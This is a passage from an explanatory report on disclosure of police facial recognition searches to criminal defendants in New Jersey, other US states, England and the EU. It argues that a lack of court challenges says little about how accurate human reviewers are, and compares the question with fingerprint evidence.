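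The judges refused to turn the thirteen items into a fixed checklist because defendants' needs vary by case, but said the basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the decision as requiring disclosure of any use in a criminal case, which goes slightly further than the opinion. If prosecutors can't produce what the court ordered, the trial judge must choose a remedy. Lerer's suggestions range from an instruction to the jury to dismissal of the charges, but the Supreme Court didn't say which would be appropriate.

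### Source code and trade secrets

The court did not order prosecutors to hand over the software's source code. For the code and other proprietary information, it used a test from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software. Prosecutors must first show good cause to keep the information confidential. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers how specific the request is, whether it has a rational basis (including any expert support), and whether a protective order could keep the information from competitors.

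The police chiefs wanted a stricter test. Disler and Reilly argued that *Pickett* applied only when prosecutors relied on the software at trial, and that a defendant should also have to show an intolerable risk that the identification procedure was suggestive. They warned that small police forces may lack both the resources and the right to produce a supplier's secrets. The Supreme Court applied *Pickett* to a search that nobody planned to use at trial and didn't adopt the extra requirement.

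Miles's lawyer had sensibly admitted to the judges that he wasn't sure the source code would help. The code doesn't contain what the software learned from its training photographs, so it reveals little about why the software scored two faces as similar. Testing the same version of the software on similar pictures would probably be more useful. Signorelli also has a point that some of the thirteen items relate to outdated software or don't exist. The request for facial measurements and their weights, for example, fits older programs better than modern ones.

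A poor defendant may still struggle to pass the test, since Arteaga succeeded with a detailed statement from an expert. Even Perritt, a legal scholar who defends police use of the technology, wants defendants to have access to the information they need to check a match.

### What state statutes require

A few states require disclosure by law, which matters most to a defendant who doesn't know there was a facial recognition search. Maryland's provision, *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024), took effect in October 2024. Montana's is *Disclosure to criminal defendants* (2023), in the Montana Code Annotated. Reason lists Washington as a third state with such a law.

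| State | Who must disclose | What | When | Remedy in the disclosure section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | The State | Whether police used facial recognition, which systems and databases, and results that led to further investigation | As the discovery rules require | None of its own |
| Montana | Police or a state department | That they used it on the defendant; related documents follow ordinary discovery law | In a timely manner before trial | Data from unlawful use is inadmissible and normally deleted |
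| Washington | State and local agencies | That they used it on the defendant | In a timely manner before trial | None of its own |

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service by agencies* impose almost the same duty as Washington's law.

Maryland's list is the most detailed, but the only search results it requires prosecutors to disclose are those "that led to further investigative action". If the analyst picks one face from 50 and police ignore the rest, the other 49 arguably fall outside the statute, and these are the kind of photographs Lynch wanted. A Maryland defendant might still get them under *Brady* or the ordinary discovery rules.

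The Maryland Rules' *Rule 4-262*, which covers the state's lower criminal courts, includes information about the "use or nonuse" of facial recognition in prosecutors' disclosures. Disclosing nonuse is valuable because a defense lawyer then doesn't have to guess whether silence means police did not use the technology. The change took effect in October 2025, according to *District Court Discovery in Maryland* (2025), a guide by the law firm FrizWoods.

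Disclosure before trial can still come too late, because a defendant may plead guilty months earlier, and one who goes to trial needs time to find an expert. In a Maryland robbery case, prosecutors revealed the facial recognition search only days before Craig Johnson's trial, without naming the software or saying whether it had produced other leads. The judge offered a postponement but refused to dismiss the case, according to the Public Justice Center, which filed a brief supporting Johnson. The jury convicted him. An appeal court reversed the conviction in August 2025, according to Berman's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose*. The decision is unreported, which limits its weight in later cases.

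Montana's remedy may do little for a defendant. It covers data from unlawful uses of facial recognition, and it isn't clear that late disclosure by police makes a lawful search unlawful. Excluding the data doesn't weaken the prosecution's case if prosecutors never meant to show it to the jury. They would lose much more if the exclusion extended to a witness's line-up identification after the search, but the section doesn't mention this. Deleting the data could even destroy the candidate list that the defence needs.

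### The rest of the United States

In states without such a statute or ruling, defendants depend on *Brady* and the ordinary discovery rules. Some judges will order disclosure, as the judge in the Washington, D.C., shooting case did, while others will follow *Knight* or *Shah*. New Jersey's ruling may persuade judges elsewhere but doesn't bind them, and it rests partly on discovery rules broader than the constitutional minimum.

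Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would do little to fill the gap. Under the version that the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, a judge could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness only if it met the reliability standards for expert testimony. A prosecutor who showed jurors a similarity score without calling an expert might well have to satisfy the rule. But the rule would not apply to a search that prosecutors keep out of the trial, and because it governs admissibility, it would not require anyone to tell the defence that a search took place.

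### England and Wales

Prosecutors in England and Wales have a broader duty than *Brady* imposes. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, they must disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or assisting the defence. The defence doesn't have to show that the material would probably have changed the verdict. A candidate list on which the suspect ranked eighth should meet the Act's test if identity is in dispute.

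A code of practice under the Act requires police to record and keep anything that may be relevant, and to list unused material for the prosecutor. This includes relevant negative information, such as the fact that witnesses saw nothing unusual. By the same logic, police should record that an operator rejected every candidate in an earlier search, or that a colleague doubted the match. Investigators must also follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect.

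If the prosecutor holds something back, the defence can ask the court to order its disclosure, but only after giving a statement of its own case. The defence also has to suspect that the material exists. An officer who thinks of a face search only as intelligence may not list it, and the prosecutor can't assess a document that nobody has mentioned. Police ordinarily don't have to prepare the list when they expect a guilty plea in a magistrates' court, where most shop theft cases end up.

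### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires police to document each retrospective facial recognition search in the case file and to show that documentation to regulators on request, but it doesn't mention showing it to the defence. The accused gets access through a 2012 EU directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings. It entitles them or their lawyer to see the material evidence that the authorities hold, whether it helps or harms their case, in time to prepare a defence. Authorities can refuse access to some material, for example if disclosure would endanger someone's life or seriously harm another investigation.

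The Act also gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. This right could cover an arrest that relied on a face match, though EU or national law can restrict it. These provisions concern high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the start date that the European Commission proposed postponing.

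The software must be able to log the database it searched, the input image that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This requirement could be more useful to the defence than the right to an explanation, because a lawyer could use the log to identify the reviewers and question them. But police have to keep these logs for only six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires a longer period, and a serious case can easily take more than six months to reach trial.

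### Which rules reach the reviewer

The statutes in Maryland, Montana and Washington mainly cover the software. Maryland's requires prosecutors to name the system and the databases but not the person who chose the suspect. A separate section of the Maryland Code (2025) covers reviewers' training and calls for officials to consider proficiency tests, but it doesn't give defendants the results. Montana requires "meaningful human review", according to the Montana Legislature, but its disclosure section requires disclosure only of the fact that police used the technology. A defendant might get documents about the review through ordinary discovery.

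*Miles* goes further than any of these because it covers the analyst's report and qualifications. It doesn't specifically mention a second reviewer, a colleague's disagreement or the analyst's error rate. A New Jersey lawyer could argue that all three show how police used the search. *Brady* can also require their disclosure if they are favourable to the defence and material, and a note in which a colleague wrote "not the same man" would be a good candidate.

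These American rules mostly concern information that already exists, so they don't fill the gaps in police records. England's code requires police to make a record, and the EU's log would preserve the reviewers' names for a while. But neither guarantees that the razor suspect's lawyer would learn which features persuaded the analyst that his client was the thief.

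## Does a lack of court challenges show that the process is sound?

Courts have published only a handful of rulings on police face searches, and none of those described so far decided how often reviewers choose the wrong person. Courts have also reported few challenges from people wrongly accused because of a false match. This would be evidence that reviewers seldom accept false matches only if wrongly accused people could be expected to challenge the searches in court.

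It is reasonable to infer from a lack of court challenges that the process is sound if wrongly accused people usually bring challenges that outsiders can find. But a lot has to happen before a police unit's mistake leads to a published ruling.

### Who argues this way

Officials rarely make this argument explicitly, and more often say they don't know of any mistakes. The NYPD received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and identified 2,510 possible matches. It says it "knows of no case" in the city of a false arrest based on a match. It also points to its several reviewers and its rule on corroboration.

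The statement is now hard to defend. In April 2025 the NYPD arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a false match, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Police held him for more than two days, and the case was later dismissed. Williams said in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* (Cranmore, 2025) that the man police wanted was eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than he was. The NYPD published its statement alongside figures for 2019, so the statement may be out of date.

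Clearview AI's chief executive made a similar claim in June 2022, writing in *Response from Clearview AI* that "we know of no instance" in which the company's technology had led to a wrongful arrest (Ton-That, 2022). That November, police arrested Quran Reid, the Atlanta man whom a Louisiana detective had linked to stolen credit cards. The AI Incident Database lists, under Clearview, the wrongful arrest and $200,000 settlement of a Georgia man who appears to be Reid.

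A supplier can easily miss such mistakes, because it normally learns how a case ended only if someone tells it. According to the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*, Ton-That accepted that police had made wrongful arrests using facial recognition but blamed "poor policing". He is partly right, because officers shouldn't arrest anyone on a lead alone. But if every wrongful arrest counts as poor policing, none can be evidence against the software. His defence also doesn't cover the human reviewers, who are part of the policing he blames.

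Neither the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner nor Police Scotland had received a complaint about retrospective searches between the start of the 2023–24 financial year and January 2025, but the Commissioner didn't treat this as evidence that the searches were accurate. Police Scotland had no data on false positives, so he concluded that it was "not possible to assess" how reliable the searches were. His review doesn't discuss court challenges.

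### From a mistake to a published ruling

A lack of court challenges doesn't show that the process is sound, because even innocent defendants may not know about the face search. The Perpetual Line-Up's *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition*, part of a Georgetown University study, states, "You can't challenge a search that you don't know about." In Miami, only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested after a search knew about it.

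In the Denver Law Review, Nathan Rouse calls one way of hiding searches "witness-washing". Police use the software's result to inform a human decision, then present that decision as entirely human. Having a reviewer makes this easier, because the reviewer can truthfully say that he compared the pictures and thought they matched.

Even if the suspect learns of the search, the case may end before a judge can rule on it. In several of the best-known wrongful arrests, prosecutors dropped the charges after the defence produced evidence such as a timesheet or a bank record. The most obvious mistakes are therefore among the least likely to produce a ruling in a criminal court. Some lead to civil lawsuits, but these often settle. A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Reid's lawsuit, according to an article listed by the AI Incident Database.

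A suspect without a good alibi may plead guilty. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. Those figures cover all crimes and mostly guilty people, so they don't show how often innocent people plead guilty after a false match, which nobody seems to have counted. But innocent suspects do face pressure to plead guilty. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police wrongly arrested, considered a plea because he feared a 20-year sentence, according to Garvie (2023). Francisco Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention despite having an alibi, according to the AI Incident Database.

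The NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, warns that other defendants may have pleaded guilty or been convicted without learning of the facial recognition search. Their cases would not appear in any list of court challenges.

A challenge also requires a lawyer with time and, usually, an expert. When a defendant can't afford an expert, federal law limits the expert's pay to $2,400, adjusted for inflation, unless judges approve more. States have their own arrangements. A thorough hearing on reliability can cost far more than the federal limit, and nobody is likely to pay for one in a minor case such as a theft of razors. The hearing in *United States v. Mitchell*, a fingerprint case, lasted five days and involved eleven expert witnesses (Caroccia, 2026, *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs*).

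The lawyer may then ask for information and be refused. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) cites a 2025 Michigan appeal, *People v. Clark*, as an example of courts ruling that a request to find out whether police had used facial recognition was too speculative. In New York, prosecutors invoked trade secrets to oppose disclosure to a man accused of stealing a pair of socks.

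Winning the motion may not help if the records don't exist. According to *Brief on Behalf of Tybear Miles* (Silberman, 2025), written by Miles's lawyer, prosecutors promised the trial judge that they would explain the missing file in writing within two weeks, but never did.

Even a successful challenge may leave no published decision. Trial judges often rule aloud or in orders that few people outside the case read, and magistrates' courts in England and Wales don't normally publish written judgments. Lesley mentions two cases in which defendants obtained pretrial hearings on facial recognition, *People v. Gomez* and *United States v. Turner*, but cites no published opinion for either. Rouse's claim that no court has tested the technology's scientific validity may therefore be slightly too strong.

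### The arithmetic of missing challenges

Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer's error eventually produces a reported challenge, and let *n* be the number of errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no reported challenges is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

| Chance that an error produces a reported challenge (*q*) | No challenges after 10 errors | After 100 errors | After 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
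| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If *q* is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that nobody outside would hear of a challenge even after reviewers made 100 serious errors. If *q* is 5%, it would be very surprising to hear of no challenges after that many errors.

The value of *q* is unknown, but it is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. The next table compares a place where police rarely disclose searches with one where they always do. The 6% is the Miami figure, and the other percentages are invented. Each percentage is a share of the people who reached that stage.

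| Stage | Police rarely disclose | Police always disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant learns of the search | 6% | 100% |
| Prosecutors don't drop the case early | 50% | 50% |
| The defendant doesn't plead guilty | 30% | 30% |
| The lawyer files a challenge | 40% | 40% |
| The court publishes a decision | 50% | 50% |
| **All five happen (*q*)** | **0.2%** | **3%** |
| **No reported challenge after 100 errors** | **83%** | **5%** |

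Disclosure makes a huge difference here, although even with full disclosure only 3 errors in 100 produce a published ruling.

The same arithmetic shows how much anyone should learn from a lack of challenges. If *q* is 0.1%, a police system that has made 10 errors has a 99% chance of facing no challenges, and one that has made 100 errors has a 90% chance. A lack of challenges therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the system with 10 errors by only about 1.1. If *q* is 5%, it multiplies those odds by about 100.

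In practice, challenges aren't independent, because lawyers copy one another. Miles's lawyer, for example, reused Arteaga's list of requests word for word. Challenges therefore tend to cluster after one succeeds, which makes a long period without any beforehand somewhat more likely than the formula gives.

In Maryland and New Jersey, a lack of court challenges could start to be some evidence that the process is sound, since prosecutors there now have clearer duties to disclose. But those duties are recent, and defence lawyers are only beginning to use them. Challenges may well increase in both states even if reviewers get better, so an increase wouldn't show that reviewers were getting worse.

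A challenge also doesn't prove that a match was wrong. Miles may be guilty, and even a correctly identified defendant has reason to challenge the search. Existing rulings mainly show that some defendants found out about a search and had lawyers willing to contest it.

### What can be said for the process

The lack of court challenges doesn't prove a cover-up either. The ACLU noted that more than 240 Florida agencies used the system that picked out Willie Lynch, running up to 8,000 searches a month, and that one might expect many challenges to its accuracy. As far as the ACLU could tell, Lynch's was the first. Police hiding their searches could explain this, but so could reviewers and detectives catching most mistakes.

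Corroboration may well catch many of the false matches that reviewers accept. If most detectives handle an unsupported match as West Fargo police reportedly handled the one to Angela Lipps, reviewers could make many such errors without causing many wrongful arrests. The process as a whole might then be fairly safe, mostly because of the detectives' work, even though the human review was weak.

The lack of complaints in Scotland is also unsurprising if few people were at risk. Police Scotland's searches produced 57 matches or leads in 2023–24, which suggests about 100 over the period without complaints. Suppose one in five was wrong and each innocent person had a 5% chance of complaining. With 20 wrong matches, the chance of no complaints would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. There would also probably be no complaints if every match was right. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show whether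 the system is very good or rather poor.

The lack of court challenges does make it doubtful that most of the people arrested after face searches are innocent. If they were, many would have alibis, and some would end up in newspapers or civil courts even if they never got a ruling from a criminal court. The public record is much less useful for judging whether 1% or 15% of the arrests are mistakes.

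### Why known cases divided by searches is not an error rate

Defenders of the technology can also point out that known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches. The usual American count is at least 15 since 2019, while Clearview alone had run nearly a million searches for US police by the time Ton-That spoke to the BBC. Dividing 15 by a million gives 0.0015%, which seems very low.

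The top number includes only false matches that led to an arrest and then became public, so it leaves out most kinds of error. The bottom number includes searches that couldn't have led to a wrongful arrest, because the reviewer rejected every candidate. In the NYPD's 2019 figures, only about a quarter of requests produced a possible match, 2,510 in all. If one in ten of those matches had been wrong, the errors would have been only 2.5% of requests.

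The Metropolitan Police's false positive rate for live cameras was also very low because it was calculated over every face scanned. Eurasia Review reports that a trial in Western Australia produced eight wrong alerts, which were 0.0009% of the more than 905,000 scans but 3.8% of the 209 alerts. An officer can usually check a live alert against the person standing there, but a match from a retrospective search may never be confirmed or ruled out so clearly.

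Detroit ran 100 searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update, and one of them led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest. That ratio of 1% is more than 600 times the seemingly national figure of 0.0015%. It isn't an error rate either, since it rests on one case in one year. But outsiders know much more about Detroit's mistakes than about those of most police departments, because the city has had several lawsuits and publishes its search totals.

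One useful error rate would be the share of reviewers' referrals to detectives that named the wrong person. Another would be the share of people arrested after a facial recognition search who were innocent. The known cases are not enough to calculate either rate.

### A century of fingerprints

Fingerprint evidence is a good test of the argument, because American courts have accepted it for more than a hundred years. On 29 June 2026, five days after its ruling in Miles's case, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided that this history wasn't enough.

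Someone broke into a restaurant in Moorestown twice in September 2018. Police lifted five fingerprints and searched a national database, and the software returned French Lee's name. An examiner then compared the prints using a four-step method called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). Only the fingerprints linked Lee to the burglaries. The process was much like a face search. Lee's lawyer complained about a familiar weakness in it, that the second examiner, who verifies a match, knows what the first one concluded.

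The lawyer relied on two scientific reports, from 2009 and 2016, that questioned how reliable such comparisons are. The 2016 report discussed tests of examiners that had found error rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. The trial judge admitted the evidence without a hearing, noting that New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprint analysis for over 100 years. The judge also treated the lack of contrary rulings as support for the method, noting that Lee had not pointed to "any cases holding that the ACE-V method is unreliable".

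All seven justices thought the judge should have held a hearing. In *State v. French G. Lee*, Rabner (2026) wrote that neither side had cited a published New Jersey decision that examined the question in depth, and that no reported case in the state had reviewed a hearing on it. The four federal rulings that prosecutors cited all predated the 2016 report. Rabner also quoted the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found that many judges had relied on earlier rulings or treated the evidence's admissibility as settled. Courts can therefore accept a kind of evidence for a hundred years while testing it much less than that history suggests.

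Prosecutors had argued that the long consensus "speaks volumes" and that a new hearing would be costly and slow. Their argument was reasonable, since a court had admitted fingerprint evidence after a thorough hearing in *Mitchell*. The 2016 report found fingerprint comparison valid in principle, though with a substantial rate of false positives. Even a brief opposing the prosecutors called it more reliable than most forensic evidence.

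Rabner did not say how the hearing should turn out. The Supreme Court of New Jersey recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct it between September 2026 and March 2027, or until a further order. Fingerprint evidence may well pass. Pease, Strauss and Goff, lawyers for the Innocence Project in the case, conclude only that historical acceptance alone may not be enough when newer science raises doubts.

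A lack of court challenges is weaker evidence of a sound process for face searches than it was for fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners testify at trial, so a defendant convicted on their evidence at least knew about it and could attack it. Even so, Lee's lawyer called no expert, and Rabner said it was "far from ideal" to ask a judge to bar long-accepted evidence without one. Fingerprint examiners have also taken tests with known answers. The two error rates in Lee's case differ by a factor of 17, so they are open to dispute, but there are no published error rates for police face reviewers.

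Mistakes can survive several expert checks when nobody knows the right answer. In 2004, after a database search, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. A court-appointed expert agreed with them. The mistake came out because Spanish police identified the man who had left the print.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from blind tests like those that White and colleagues suggested in their passport study, with known answers hidden among a unit's ordinary searches. In such a test the organisers notice every mistake, so a lack of mistakes means a great deal. Suppose reviewers face 300 searches in which the right person is absent, and choose nobody in any of them. The highest error rate reasonably consistent with that result, *p*, comes from

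(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

This gives about 1%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no errors. After only 30 such searches, the same calculation gives about 10%, so a small test with no errors wouldn't be very reassuring. The test would also need searches in which the right person is present, with images as poor and look-alikes as close as in real cases.

Audits of closed cases would show what happens after the review. Auditors should take a random sample of the names that reviewers sent to detectives, including people who pleaded guilty and people whom police never charged, and then look for evidence about identity that doesn't depend on the face. The audit in Detroit's settlement was narrower because it covered only whether police had independent evidence, and police can identify the right person without such evidence. Some cases would remain uncertain,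 and auditors should report these separately instead of assuming the match was correct.

In one of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's examples, a customer hit a door steward over the head with a bottle, and a face search on an image from the premises led police to a man from north-west England. The victim then picked him from a book of 12 photographs. The commissioner presents the case as a success, and it may be one, but the same resemblance could have led to both the software's match and the victim's choice. An auditor would want to know whether the man was in Scotland that night.

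Most existing audits assess compliance rather than accuracy. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator examined how Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire police use facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. For retrospective searches, the regulator rated West Yorkshire's compliance "reasonable" and Greater Manchester's only "limited", partly because Greater Manchester had no policy for using the national database. A force without a policy is probably more likely to make mistakes. But a force could comply with every rule and still accept many false matches, and these ratings don't measure how often that happens.

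Complete logs of every search, the reviewer's decision and the outcome of the case would make both tests and audits easier. Police Scotland's database bureau receives monthly counts of searches but doesn't track how many produced a match. Its retention policy also requires probe images from unsuccessful searches to be removed within 48 hours. This protects people's privacy but prevents anyone from checking later whether the reviewer overlooked the culprit. Police could keep a small random sample of those images under tight restrictions.

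The NYPD used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019, according to Amnesty International figures in Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. The details stayed confidential, and in February 2025 an appeal court ordered the department to release documents. Those files may show how officers used the searches, but they can show how often the reviewers were right only if someone recorded what happened to the people the reviewers chose.
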